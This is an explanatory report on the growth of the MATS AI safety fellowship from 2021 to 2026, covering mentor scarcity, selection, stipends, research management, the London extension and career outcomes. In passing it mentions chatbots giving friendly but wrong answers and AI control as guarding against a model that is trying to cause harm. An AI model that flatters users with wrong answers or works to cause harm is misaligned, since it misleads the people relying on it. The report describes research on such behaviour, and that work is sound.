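# Growth of the MATS alignment research program, 2024–2026

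## What MATS is and how it worked before 2024

MATS is a research fellowship for people who want to work on AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. A nonprofit, MATS Research, runs it from Berkeley and London. Each participant works full time for about three months under an experienced researcher, called a mentor, and many then stay on for a longer extension. MATS now stands for "Machine Alignment Transparency and Security", according to its *Frequently asked questions*, though the program began under another name. MATS called its participants "scholars" for most of its history but now prefers "fellows". According to its current home page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 people have taken part since late 2021.

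### A shortage of supervision

Ryan Kidd, who has led the program with Christian Smith since 2022, became interested in AI safety during a physics PhD in Brisbane. In a 2024 talk, *Ryan Kidd on AI safety fieldbuilding*, he recalled that when he finished the degree, there was not much of a pipeline into the field and newcomers had trouble getting in.

In the spring of 2022, the organizers explained their reasoning in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022), the call for the second cohort. They believed that many people with enough talent for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) stayed out of it because they knew nobody who could supervise them, had no peers to discuss research with, or could not afford, or would not risk, months without a salary. Reading courses already existed, but the organizers thought that working one-to-one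 with a mentor taught research faster.

Potential mentors could often spare only an hour or two a week to discuss a scholar's research, as Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) observed in MATS's retrospective on its summer 2023 cohort. MATS handles the salary, desk, housing and any visa that mentors would otherwise have to arrange for a junior researcher. In return for their time, mentors get research assistance, a source of future hires and some management experience, benefits that Kidd listed in the slides for his talk *AI Safety Fieldbuilding*.

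MATS can make better use of mentors' time, but it can do little to increase how much is available. The organizers called mentor time their limiting constraint in 2022, and years later Kidd told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that mentorship was still the field's main bottleneck. MATS therefore lets mentors shape the program to their own preferences and is highly selective. In the 2022 call, the organizers wrote that they would sooner reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one. Kidd similarly told Haimes that MATS picks the people it can bring into leading research fastest, rather than those the program would improve most.

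Choosing people for their promise is a sensible way to use scarce supervision, but it makes the results harder to interpret because those people might have done well anyway. Any claim about what MATS achieved therefore depends on what scholars would have done without it. Rocket and colleagues put this question to the summer 2023 scholars. Half said they might have done independent research that summer, 46% might have studied on their own, and 41% might have worked at a technology company (they could choose several answers). Only 13 thought it likely that they would have found mentored research elsewhere. All 17 scholars who answered a further, optional question thought the summer would have been less useful without MATS, but they were a small, self-selected group judging a program they had just finished.

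### One scholar's way through the program, summer 2023

MATS scholars apply to a stream, a research agenda led by one or more mentors, much as a doctoral applicant writes to a particular supervisor. The call for summer 2023, *SERI MATS* (2023), named 15 mentors, each with a stream. For example, an applicant in April 2023 who wanted to work on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network, would choose mentors in that field and have a month to answer their questions.

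Some of these amounted to small research projects. One mentor asked applicants to spend about ten hours, and at most 20, trying to make progress on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability. Another asked them to write a set of questions to which chatbots would give friendly but wrong answers, then spend several hours testing models on it. A third asked whether a certain mathematical ideal of rational choice captures what a powerful intelligence is. Owain Evans set no questions. MATS received 461 applications and accepted 69 people, about 15%. Acceptance rates ranged from zero to 31% depending on the mentor, and one mentor accepted nobody because he or she found no application good enough.

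The 69 scholars began with four weeks of remote training in June. MATS offered them a course, Alignment 201, with four discussion sessions. About a quarter of the scholars attended none of the sessions and only about 15% attended all four, probably because many mentors had assigned their own reading and some had told scholars to give the course lower priority. Two mentors also used the month as another round of selection, ending with a research sprint. Sixty scholars continued in the program after the training.

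The research phase, which is now the main program, came next. In 2023 it lasted eight weeks, from July 10 to September 1, and most scholars spent it in a Berkeley office next door to Constellation, a workspace for AI safety researchers. Scholars' freedom depended on their mentor. Around a quarter reported total control over the direction of their research, another quarter took a project from a list or had one assigned, and the rest fell somewhere in between. Roughly half had a mentor who discussed only the broad outline of the project, while the others' mentors discussed in detail how to carry it out.

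Halfway through, every scholar had to submit a research plan. Each plan described a way AI might cause harm, how the research could reduce that danger, and a project with concrete steps. One staff member and seven alumni graded the plans, which averaged 74 out of 100. Most of the marks scholars lost were on the first two parts, and they did better on the project. The grade is a rough measure because some scholars neglected the plan when they did not need it, and some mentors told them to continue their research instead.

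The phase ended with a day-long symposium where scholars gave ten-minute talks to each other and to Berkeley-area researchers. A third of the projects involved evaluations or demonstrations of what AI models can do, and a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability.

MATS accepted 25 of the 33 scholars who applied for the extension phase, which then lasted about four months. It looked mainly at mentors' endorsements, grades on the research plan and whether the scholar had already won outside funding. Sixteen of the 25 went to the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office that Kidd and Smith helped found.

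MATS still uses most of this sequence in 2026, but it has added a step at the start. It now groups its streams into seven tracks, which are broad areas such as empirical research or policy and governance. Applicants first choose tracks, and those who progress then apply to streams within them.

### What mentors, research managers and MATS each provide

Mentors supply the research judgment. They help scholars choose a research question, point out misconceptions and introduce them to other researchers. In the summer 2023 survey, 61% of scholars attributed at least half of the value of MATS to their mentor. Those who attributed less often still rated their mentors highly, but had also benefited a lot from other scholars and the Berkeley research community.

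Research managers are MATS employees who help with nearly everything around the research, including planning projects, restarting stalled ones, and preparing papers and grant applications. Today they meet most scholars and mentors every week. The job grew out of Scholar Support, a coaching service that MATS introduced in winter 2022–23, as the organizers explained in *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* (2023). Scholar Support kept what scholars said confidential from mentors. Mentors helped decide who would progress in the program, so struggling scholars had a reason to hide their difficulties from them, and the organizers wanted scholars to have someone else to tell.

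Five coaches did this work in summer 2023. They held 197 meetings with 49 of the 60 scholars, but ten scholars accounted for half of the hours. Rocket and colleagues asked those who had used the service how large a grant they would have accepted instead. The mean answer was $3,705 and the median $750. The median is the better guide to what a typical scholar got out of the service, because one scholar raised the mean by answering $40,000, which they confirmed was not a typo.

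After that summer, the coaches doubted that strict confidentiality was worthwhile. Mentors would have benefited from knowing how their scholars were doing, and the coaches could have helped more if they had known what the mentors wanted. The coaches planned to start reporting to mentors, with the scholars' consent. By the next cohort, the service had become "Research Management" and mentors were rating it too, according to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*.

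MATS provides scholars with a stipend, travel, housing, an office and meals. In 2023 it also employed a community manager, whom scholars could see about conflicts or their mental health. It held 23 seminars with outside speakers that year, but attendance was low, so the staff decided to hold 12 to 16 the next time.

### From a Stanford pilot to MATS, 2021 to 2023

The program started in late 2021 as a trial at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a Stanford group concerned with threats to humanity's survival. The trial had one mentor, Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Its five participants spent six weeks in a part-time online reading group and then two months on research projects. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that became Coefficient Giving in late 2025, supported the program from the beginning.

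Kidd was one of the five. He told Haimes that he met the organizers in Berkeley during the pilot and advised them on how to run it, and that they invited him to help with the next round. Of the two people who had started the program, Oliver Zhang then left to co-found the Center for AI Safety, while Victor Warlop stayed for one more cohort before leaving. Smith joined shortly afterwards. MATS's team page lists Kidd and Smith as its co-founders, which is fair for the organization they built, although Zhang and Warlop started the pilot.

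For the second cohort, in summer 2022, Kidd himself chose mentors whose writing had influenced him or who happened to be around the Berkeley office where he was working. About 30 scholars came, more than he had expected, and he told Haimes that his choice of mentors later struck him as an arbitrary way to steer a research field. That autumn, *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort* (2022) listed 17 mentors, including Neel Nanda and Owain Evans.

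The London extension dates from the same period. Conjecture, an AI safety company there, provided office space and operations support so that scholars who had started in Berkeley could continue their work in London. Open Philanthropy paid for this in October 2022 and, as it recorded in *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* (2023), again in April 2023 for the third cohort. By autumn 2023 the extension had moved to LISA.

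In 2022 the program was called the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program, with "ML" standing for machine learning. By October 2023 the organizers were calling it "MATS (previously SERI MATS)" in *Apply for MATS Winter 2023* (2023). Around the same time, "Alignment Theory" in the full name became "Alignment & Theory", which MATS still used on its home page in spring 2024. The pilot had aimed at theory in the narrow sense of reasoning about alignment from first principles without running experiments. The summer 2023 projects had moved well away from that, and the current name omits the word "theory".

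### The summer 2023 baseline

| Cohort | Scholars | Mentors | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, pilot from late 2021 | 5 | 1 | Kidd, speaking to Haimes |
| 2.0, summer 2022 | about 30 | at least 6 announced | Kidd, speaking to Haimes; *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* |
| 3.0, winter 2022–23 | 57 | 17 announced | *SERI MATS*; *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort* |
| 4.0, summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | Rocket and colleagues |

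The first four cohorts had roughly 150 people in total, close to the 155 that MATS reported in October 2023. The mentor numbers for the second and third cohorts come from calls for applications, so they include everyone who had agreed to take part, whether or not they ended up supervising anyone.

The baseline for later growth is 60 scholars, selected from 461 applicants, and 15 mentors. Fifty of the scholars worked in person and ten worked remotely. The scholar count excludes nine people who did only the training month, so 15% of applicants entered the training phase but only 13% reached the research phase.

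Growth had almost stopped by summer 2023, when the cohort was three scholars larger than the one before it. Ten of its 15 mentors were returning. Growth slowed partly because MATS was short of funds and had to cap the number of scholars. Its executives divided the places among the mentors, up to the number each was willing to take, and sometimes gave an experienced mentor a fourth scholar before giving a newer mentor a first. Mentors had four scholars each on average.

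## Winter 2023–24: 63 scholars and a shortage of funding

The fifth cohort was only slightly larger than the fourth. Sixty-three scholars took part in the main program, which ran from January 8 to March 15, 2024, and MATS would have accepted more if it had had the money. When MATS (2023) opened applications the previous October, it said it was short of funds and asked readers for donations. In November, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* (2023), Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totaling $2,641,368 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that collected donations for MATS. MATS later told its smaller donors on Manifund, a charitable crowdfunding site, that they had paid for 8.5 additional scholars at $22,400 each.

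The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, published in spring 2024, gives the number of mentors as 20 in its summary but later gives it as 23 and names them all, seven returning and 16 new. The list of names is the better evidence. By that count, the number of mentors had risen by about half since the summer while the number of scholars had risen by 5%, so the average number of scholars per mentor fell from four to less than three. Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, had ten scholars, which left 53 for the other 22 mentors.

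### Choosing mentors, then dividing the places

MATS chose its mentors before its scholars. Prospective mentors filled in a form, which MATS's executives reviewed. They considered how much the applicant's research might reduce the risk of a catastrophe, what experts they trusted thought of it, and how much research and supervision experience the applicant had. An unusual agenda could count in an applicant's favor because it might open up a new approach.

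The executives also thought that a researcher who already had plenty of students or new hires would gain less from MATS than one who had none. MATS estimated that there were about 500 technical AI safety researchers, so a program with 60 scholars at a time could shift the field toward whatever its mentors worked on. The value of each mentor also depended on who else was in the cohort. MATS therefore wanted a range of research directions, so that some might succeed even if others failed. It planned one cohort at a time and preferred to fund another scholar now rather than save the money for a later cohort.

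MATS said it started with mentors mainly because they were the best judges of who could contribute to their projects. Its other reason was that funders gave partly according to how much they liked the mentors, so the choice of mentors helped determine how many scholars MATS could afford.

The executives then divided the places much as they had in the summer, giving each one to the mentor for whom another scholar would add the most value, up to each mentor's own maximum. This rule could favor an experienced mentor, but a new mentor's first scholar might add more value than an experienced mentor's eighth. MATS described no formula for estimating these values, so the division depended on the executives' judgment.

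MATS wrote that both money and mentor time limited the size of the cohort. Money was the tighter limit for most mentors, who received fewer scholars than they had asked for. But some mentors got their maximum and two exceeded it, so extra funding would probably have added few scholars to those streams.

In a survey, 95% of mentors with room for another scholar said that adding one would have taken time from their own projects, and 20% said that it would have taken time from their other scholars. The median scholar reported communicating with their mentor for two hours a week. A larger budget would have produced a larger cohort but left established researchers less time for their own research. MATS cited this loss of research time to justify its high bar for admission.

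MATS introduced research managers partly to make better use of mentors' time. In autumn 2023, it tested the role with one mentor, Ethan Perez. A staff member met each of his scholars every week, asked what was holding up the project, and sent Perez a written report. Perez said the notes gave him almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins, and MATS extended the service to most of the winter cohort.

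The mentors who used it that winter liked it. The median mentor valued it at $3,000, three times the median scholar's figure, but estimated that it added only four productive hours over the ten weeks. More than half of mentors said they would probably not have found time to do the work themselves, so the main benefit may have been support that scholars would otherwise have gone without.

### 429 applicants and a programming test

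MATS received 429 applications, 32 fewer than for summer 2023, and accepted about 15% of applicants into the main program, up from 13% that summer. Acceptance rates again varied widely between mentors, from 2.6% to 33%. Most mentors set demanding questions. David Dalrymple, for example, asked applicants for their favorite definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a mathematical model that combines smooth change, sudden jumps and chance.

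Nanda's applicants had to pass a second round. He accepted 30 people into a remote course that lasted about a month and ended with a research sprint done in pairs. Ten of them then won places in the main program, mostly based on their work in the sprint, and MATS's 15% figure includes only those ten.

To save mentors doing experimental work from testing applicants themselves, MATS also introduced a test of general programming ability, run by the company CodeSignal. But MATS could afford tests for only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors still had to read every application to decide who should take one. One mentor spent time choosing candidates for coding interviews before learning that MATS wanted to hold them only in exceptional cases, and in the end none took place.

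Of the accepted scholars, 40% had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants. Mentors could use the scores when choosing scholars, so this difference does not show that the test identifies good researchers. Some mentors gave the scores little weight, and two accounted for a disproportionate share of the accepted scholars with lower scores. One of these two rejected an applicant with a perfect score and another with a nearly perfect score, but told MATS in a later survey that the applicants had less programming experience than the mentor wanted. MATS bought enough tests to screen applicants more widely for the next cohort.

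Almost half of the scholars admitted were students, 28% had a PhD or were working toward one, and 3% had never been to college.

### The stipend cut

A separate charity, AI Safety Support, paid the scholars' stipends. The rate in summer 2023 had been $40 an hour. MATS then asked alumni for the lowest stipend they would have accepted. The average, counting the 35% who would have come for nothing, was $2,160 a month, or $13.50 an hour for a 40-hour week. MATS and AI Safety Support settled on $30 an hour, which would have been enough for 85% of the alumni.

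Some alumni explained that they had savings or a job to return to, or that MATS already covered their housing and food. MATS recognized two weaknesses in the survey. Alumni, unlike applicants, already knew how useful the program had been to them, and anyone who had found the stipend too low would never have become an alumnus. MATS had heard of one person who did not apply because of the new rate, but there may have been others.

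Total pay fell less sharply than the hourly rate because the main program had grown from eight weeks to ten. A full-time scholar earned $12,000 over ten weeks, compared with $12,800 for eight weeks at the old rate.

MATS estimated that the lower rate let it accept about 18 more scholars, though a simple calculation gives about 16. Stipends of $12,000 for 63 scholars come to $756,000. At $40 an hour, each stipend would have been $16,000 for ten weeks, and the same money would have paid for about 47 scholars.

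Nanda's training course may explain the gap between 16 and 18. Twenty-four of his trainees each received $4,800, which would have been $6,400 at the old rate. With those payments included, the stipend budget would have covered only about 45 scholars in the main program, 18 fewer than MATS accepted. MATS did not publish its own calculation, so the match could be a coincidence.

Both results assume that MATS had a fixed sum it could spend only on stipends. This is plausible because, according to Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program (November 2023)* (2023), Open Philanthropy recommended $732,631 to AI Safety Support for this cohort, close to the $756,000 cost of the main program's stipends.

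If MATS could have moved money between stipends and other costs, the effect of the cut was smaller. If the $22,400 reported to Manifund donors was the full cost of adding a scholar, including the stipend, the old stipend rate would have raised that cost to $26,400. The same total would then have paid for 53 scholars instead of 63. The total was not really fixed, since MATS thought a lower cost per scholar might attract more donations.

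The old rate is slightly uncertain. In an analysis of its alumni later in 2024, MATS gave the summer 2023 stipend as $4,800 a month, or $30 an hour, which would mean there was no cut. This is probably a mistake, because MATS had explained in detail in the retrospective why it lowered the rate.

### What scholars and mentors reported

At the end of the program, scholars rated their likelihood of recommending MATS to others at 9.2 out of 10 on average. They rated the mentorship 8.1, and 38% called it the most valuable part of the program. Half of the rest chose their fellow scholars. Mentors rated their likelihood of recommending MATS at 8.2, and fewer of them than expected found that it had advanced their own research agenda. MATS thought first-time mentors had hoped for more than was possible in ten weeks.

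Scholars also rated their own abilities on a ten-point scale at the beginning and end of the program. Their ratings rose by an average of 1.53 points for technical skill and 1.35 for research taste, the ability to judge which directions are worth pursuing. MATS had no comparison group, such as applicants who had narrowly missed a place, so it is unclear how much of the increase was due to MATS and how much would have come from ten weeks of full-time research anywhere.

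Mentors made their assessments halfway through. MATS asked them what each scholar would be likely to achieve within a year "if they wanted to", and received answers for 56 of the 63:

| Outcome that the mentor thought within reach | Scholars | Share of the 56 |
|---|---|---|
| First-author paper at a top conference | 43 | 77% |
| Job offer from a safety team at an AI lab | 23 | 41% |
| Founding a new AI safety research organization | 9 | 16% |

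After about five weeks, mentors made these forecasts of what scholars could do. They had picked the scholars themselves, so they had some reason to keep seeing promise in them. The forecasts also don't show how much MATS contributed, because a scholar who could publish at a top conference in March might have been able to do so in January. Checking whether the mentors were right would require a later count of papers, jobs and new organizations.

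MATS had similarly written, when discussing its summer 2023 results, that a scholar's impact is hard to judge until three to 12 months after the program. It also thought it plausible that the top one to five scholars account for most of a cohort's impact. If so, average satisfaction is a poor guide to what a cohort achieved.

The survey of scholars' alternatives is better evidence of the difference MATS made, although it too relies on prediction. At the start of the program, MATS asked scholars what they would most likely have done that winter if it did not exist. About 24% said they would have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21% would have worked at a technology company outside alignment. Eight scholars (13%) would have done alignment research with a mentor, and another 13% would have taken classes.

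MATS wrote in its summary that scholars could give several answers, but the question's instructions were to pick one. If they each picked one, at least 37% expected to be doing alignment research even without MATS. MATS gave most of that group a mentor and colleagues, while it may have changed the field of those headed to technology companies. The results can't be compared directly with those from summer 2023, when scholars could choose several alternatives.

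Scholars saw funding as a bigger obstacle to a career in AI safety at the end of the program than at the start, and only having too few publications worried more of them. MATS suggested that fewer mentors had hired their scholars straight away than in the summer, and noted that scholars had just been awarded a stipend when they were first asked. At the start, 69% had little confidence in their ability to write a grant proposal, but by the end 82% were confident.

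### Interpretability and the case for policy work

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, featured in 52% of the scholars' final presentations and filled the first of the symposium's two days. Mechanistic interpretability alone featured in 37%. MATS thought this was too much and planned to take fewer scholars in that area and more in evaluations, scalable oversight and control. Scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check unaided, and control aims to prevent harm even from a model that is trying to cause it.

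Kidd gave more detail in the comments on the retrospective, where he classified scholars' research instead of their talks:

| Research area | Winter 2023–24 | Planned for summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 44% | 35% |
| Oversight and control | 17% | 27% |
| Evaluations and demonstrations | 18% | 17% |

Interpretability would still be the largest area, which Kidd attributed to the interests of the available mentors and applicants. Oversight and control would grow by almost exactly as much as interpretability shrank. Evaluations would not grow, despite the stated plan.

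A commenter named Akash, who worked in AI policy, wanted a larger change. He noted that the three organizations scholars most wanted to meet at the MATS career fair were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. He suspected that most scholars could do more good at a government AI safety institute, at an independent evaluator such as METR, or by starting something new. He argued that the big AI companies could already attract and pay for talented researchers, while governments found it much harder. He pointed to the ERA fellowship, a similar program that was devoting two-thirds of its places to governance, including technical governance.

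Kidd replied that scholars mostly wanted to continue the research they had begun, and that several of the leading teams in those areas were at the companies. New organizations were also struggling to find money. He warned against reading too much into the survey, because only 23 scholars had answered it and it asked who should come to the fair, not where they planned to work. Nanda, who acknowledged his bias as a DeepMind employee, added that some alignment research needs direct access to the most advanced models and that company safety teams are good places for early-career researchers to learn.

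Akash answered that MATS influenced the cohort's interests by choosing both the mentors and the scholars. This was his best argument, and MATS's account of its selection process supports it. Applicants competed to work on their mentors' agendas, so a cohort with many interpretability mentors was bound to include many people who wanted interpretability jobs.

The commenters also disagreed about scholars' motives. Kidd reported that mentors had rated the median scholar 8 out of 10 for commitment to reducing the risks of AI, and had given 85% of scholars at least a 6. Another commenter objected that many of those mentors worked at the companies or closely with them, and so were poor judges of whether prestige drew someone there.

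Kidd then compared the two groups of mentors and found that those at the companies had given lower ratings, averaging 7.3 against 8.0 from the others. He thought the company mentors might be stricter judges or their scholars might be less committed, and that both were probably true. The other commenter found the second explanation much more likely. The ratings cannot distinguish between the explanations because the two groups rated different scholars.

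Kidd's main answer on policy work was that MATS had tried to find mentors and mostly failed. It had supported two governance researchers in winter 2022–23, but neither took scholars beyond the training phase. It approached seven more in summer 2023, but only one was interested, and another attempt that winter had little success. Kidd thought that other fellowships were already using most of the available mentors. Some researchers might also have avoided MATS because of its links to alignment and to Berkeley's rationalist community, a social circle long interested in AI risk.

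His explanation accounts for much of the slow start, but the latest search went better. MATS contacted 25 people in governance, policy and national security, asked them to pass the message on, and received seven expressions of interest. Four governance mentors were due to take part in summer 2024. Kidd wrote that MATS now had enough money for its summer plans and would expand governance work the following winter if more strong mentors came forward.

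## The extension phase in London, 2024 to 2026

Most of the papers and job offers that mentors forecast for their winter 2023–24 scholars would have to come after the ten-week main program. Ten weeks is usually enough to settle on a question and get some early results, but rarely enough to finish a paper. Scholars who wanted more time could apply for the extension phase. MATS numbers each extension after its cohort, so the one that followed cohort 5.0 is 5.1.

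In a retrospective on 5.1, MATS reported that almost all the scholars stayed on because they wanted to continue their research. They felt they had only just built momentum and were far from publishable results. One of them, Sara Price, thought the extension was the most valuable part of MATS because its looser structure left more time to explore and to work with people from other streams.

### Why scholars went to London

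Immigration rules were one reason for holding the extension in London. MATS told applicants in September 2024 that many foreign scholars entered the United States under a visa waiver program, which allows stays of up to 90 days. The main program took up 68 of those days. A B-1 business visitor visa allows up to 180 days but can take much longer to get. In Britain, scholars could get a visa for up to six months of independent research, enough for the whole extension.

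London was also the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues argued in their announcement of LISA. The British government had set up its AI Safety Institute there. Many researchers and engineers in the city wanted to work on AI safety but were unable or unwilling to move to California.

LISA opened in September 2023. Its early tenants included Apollo Research and Leap Labs, both research organizations founded by MATS alumni, and BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety. MATS scholars there shared an office with several possible employers. When LISA later advertised for a chief executive, it wrote that the office had become a base for half a dozen training programs and for researchers affiliated with more than 50 other organizations and universities.

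Many strong scholars finished MATS, or a relevant PhD, and still could not find a job in AI safety because there were so few openings. MATS could not solve this problem by training people, but Fox and colleagues hoped LISA would also help with it. LISA offered these scholars a desk and colleagues while they did independent research, and it planned to handle the legal and financial administration for those starting new organizations.

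Kidd and Smith co-founded LISA and, according to its appeal for funding, served as unpaid non-executive directors. LISA's operations director, Mike Brozowski, had previously managed MATS's business operations in London. MATS was therefore sending scholars to an office its leaders helped govern, and in spring 2024 each scholar there received a separate invoice for using it. Smith left the board in July 2024, according to the company records in Endole's *Safe Ai London Ltd*, but MATS still lists Kidd as a board member.

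The two organizations also shared a funder, Open Philanthropy. It helped pay for LISA's first six months and, according to its *London Initiative for Safe AI London Coworking Space*, later recommended £640,000 over two years. Open Philanthropy could therefore be paying for a scholar's main program, their extension grant and part of the cost of their desk.

These ties make MATS's praise of LISA less useful as evidence, even if no one profited from them. Henry Sleight, who also sat on LISA's advisory board, wrote on behalf of MATS in LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations* that the 2023 extension would not have been possible without LISA. He gave one concrete example, a scholar who took a job at one of LISA's member organizations.

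LISA's list of recent papers by people working in its office is also weak evidence. All five appeared in September or October 2023, within weeks of the office opening, so most of the research must have been done before it opened.

### Getting into the spring 2024 extension

The 5.1 extension ran from April 1 to July 25, 2024. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 scholars who applied (72%). MATS reported that the previous extension had 26 scholars, although Rocket and colleagues had reported 25.

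As in 2023, MATS judged applicants by their mentor's endorsement, their research plan and whether they had found their own funding. This funding generally came from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that supports individual researchers working on catastrophic risks.

Because scholars needed outside money, grantmakers had a say in who could continue. In an older FAQ for applicants, MATS told scholars to secure money midway through the main program for their housing, living costs and office space, and promised workshops on writing grant applications. A scholar therefore had to persuade a funder to support another four months of a project that was about five weeks old. This may help explain why the winter cohort worried more about funding at the end of the main program than at the start.

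Of the 36 scholars, 16 (about 45%) worked from LISA, 16 (about 45%) worked remotely, and four (11%) worked from FAR Labs, a shared AI safety office in Berkeley. Most 5.1 scholars did not come to London, although MATS wrote that most scholars do so for the extension. Remote scholars mainly cited visas and personal reasons. Of those who signed up for LISA, 58% worked there regularly, 25% less often, and 17% little or not at all.

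### Four months with little structure

MATS deliberately imposed few requirements during the extension, so conference deadlines shaped much of the work. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, accepted papers until May 22, and a workshop on mechanistic interpretability accepted them until May 29. Scholars who started on April 1 and aimed for either deadline had less than two months to turn their results into a paper.

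Mentors were usually less available than they had been in Berkeley, so scholars found research managers more helpful. MATS had employed one person in London during the previous extension. It now had the equivalent of two full-time research managers there, who offered every scholar regular meetings and helped with conference papers. The London team also started a weekly series of short talks and arranged a visit to Google DeepMind, where scholars could pitch their projects to safety researchers.

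Henning Bartsch, the retrospective's main author, is a research manager at MATS in London, which is a reason for some caution about its praise for research management. He did report faults in the service. Less experienced scholars were unsure how to make use of a manager. In one case, new scholars were extending a former scholar's research without knowing about that person, and an early introduction could have saved them several weeks.

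No scholars dropped out. About a third felt their output had fallen short of their original goals, a third felt it had met them and a third felt it had exceeded them. Some missed the company and energy of the main program. Scholars advised future participants to find collaborators early and to plan for a mentor who might be much harder to reach.

### Papers and jobs by December 2024

MATS surveyed the 36 scholars twice. Near the end of the extension, 16 scholars, most of whom worked at LISA, answered questions about their plans. About five months after it ended, 18 took part in a second survey and interviews. Scholars who were doing well may have been more willing to reply.

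About 75% of scholars had published their research in some form, such as a conference paper, a blog post or code. MATS was inconsistent about how much of it had passed peer review. In the summary of its retrospective, it wrote that conferences had accepted 57% of the published work, which would mean that about 43% of all scholars had an accepted paper. Later in the retrospective, it wrote that 57% of the total cohort had published a peer-reviewed paper.

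The lower figure is somewhat more likely. No whole number of people out of 16, 18 or 36 rounds to 57%, but eight out of 14 does. If 14 of the 18 people in the later survey had published something, the share would be 78%, close to the 75% that MATS reported. But MATS did not give the counts, so this match could be a coincidence.

The career results come from the 18 people in the later survey. MATS found that 61% of them (11 people) were working full time on AI safety and 22% (four) were doing some work related to it. The other 17% (three) had no job. In its summary, MATS also sorted people by what they were doing:

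| Situation in early December 2024 | Share | People, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 33% | 6 |
| PhD | 22% | 4 |
| Job at a technical AI safety organization | 6% | 1 |
| Building skills in industry, outside AI safety | 6% | 1 |
| No job | 17% | 3 |

These categories cover only 15 people. Elsewhere in the retrospective, MATS wrote that about 17% had found work at established organizations, which would be three people instead of one. The higher figure fits the total of 18 better, because the table adds up to 18 if that row has three people and the scholar who co-founded Decode Research, a safety organization, is counted separately. MATS may instead have counted some employers as established organizations but not as technical safety organizations.

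By either count, few scholars had moved into a salaried safety job. At least seven of the 11 people working full time on AI safety must have been independent researchers or PhD students, because at most four people outside those two groups could have been working in the field. Independent research often depends on short grants, and most of the scholars considering it had told MATS they were worried about its stability.

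MATS also compared scholars' plans with their outcomes where it had both. It found no clear case of a scholar who planned to join a frontier lab (a company building the most advanced AI models) and then did so, though several had tried. One person joined a frontier lab in a technical job unrelated to safety, and at least one who had aimed for a lab was unemployed. Two scholars whose first choice was a PhD had started or continued one. Another got a job at a safety organization and thought they probably wouldn't have got it without MATS.

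These results suggest that the mentors were too optimistic in the winter, when they thought 41% of scholars could get a job offer from a lab's safety team within a year. The later survey took place nearly ten months after those forecasts, but it is not a fair test of them, because scholars whom labs hired straight from the main program did not need an extension, and half of the extension scholars did not take part in the survey.

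Near the end of the extension, most scholars doubted that they had enough technical experience, and some pointed out that top labs asked for three to five years of engineering work. They also worried about how few safety jobs there were. Scholars' median certainty about their career plans was 6.5 on a ten-point scale.

MATS called the three scholars' unemployment a partial failure in how it prepared people to leave. Some scholars had no backup plan, and some lacked the skills or experience that employers wanted. MATS planned to offer more career coaching and to identify at-risk scholars earlier. Coaching could help individual scholars compete, but it would do little about the shortage of openings that Fox and colleagues had described.

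### Longer extensions and MATS funding

MATS planned another extension of about four months for the summer 2024 cohort, from September 9 to December 20, according to its *Program Overview*. In its September 2024 call for applications for the following winter, MATS again offered a four-month extension, in London by default, and said admission to it would depend largely on mentors' endorsements and outside funding.

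In March 2025, MATS announced new extension rules, starting with the summer 2025 cohort. The extension would last six to 12 months, still in London by default. Admission would depend largely on a mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the research plan, in which scholars and reviewers don't know each other's identities. MATS no longer listed outside funding as a condition.

That autumn, MATS reported that 75 of the 98 summer 2025 scholars were continuing for six months. MATS had accepted roughly 80% of applicants into recent extensions, according to its *Summer 2025*.

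| Cohort | Length of its extension | Scholars who continued | Share of the cohort | Share of applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | about 4 months | 25 | 42% | 76% |
| Winter 2023–24 | about 4 months | 36 | 57% | 72% |
| Summer 2025 | 6 to 12 months | 75 | 77% | about 80% |

The acceptance rate rose only slightly, so most of the growth came from larger cohorts and from a larger share of scholars applying for extensions. About 55% of the summer 2023 scholars applied, compared with 79% of the next cohort. If MATS accepted 80% of applicants from summer 2025, about 94 of the 98 scholars must have applied.

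The extension also came to make up most of the research time in MATS. In spring 2024, 36 scholars spent nearly 17 weeks each in the extension, or about 600 scholar-weeks in total, slightly fewer than the 630 in the main program. A six-month extension for 75 scholars comes to about 1,950 scholar-weeks, twice the 980 that the summer 2025 cohort spent in the main program. These totals assume that everyone stayed for the full period.

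MATS probably began paying for extensions itself in 2025, starting with the summer cohort. Under the September 2024 rules, scholars still needed outside money. A month later, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant for up to ten mentors and scholars to continue, according to Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* (2024), so some funding was already going through a central organization. MATS then dropped the outside-funding requirement in its March 2025 call, and three-quarters of the next cohort stayed on, which would have been difficult if each person had needed a separate grant.

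In its answers to applicants in autumn 2025, MATS still told scholars to secure their own funding and gave the length of the extension as four to six months. This suggests a later date, but MATS had not fully updated the answers. They also gave the summer 2025 dates for the winter 2026 program, so the funding rule was probably out of date too.

By July 2026 at the latest, MATS was giving extension scholars a stipend and computing resources, according to its job advertisement *Program Manager* (2026). MATS now tells applicants that they do not need their own funding because it will arrange a stipend, housing and computing. According to its August 2026 call, the stipend is $7,680 a month, 20% more than in the main program. For 80 scholars over six months, stipends alone would cost about $3.7 million.

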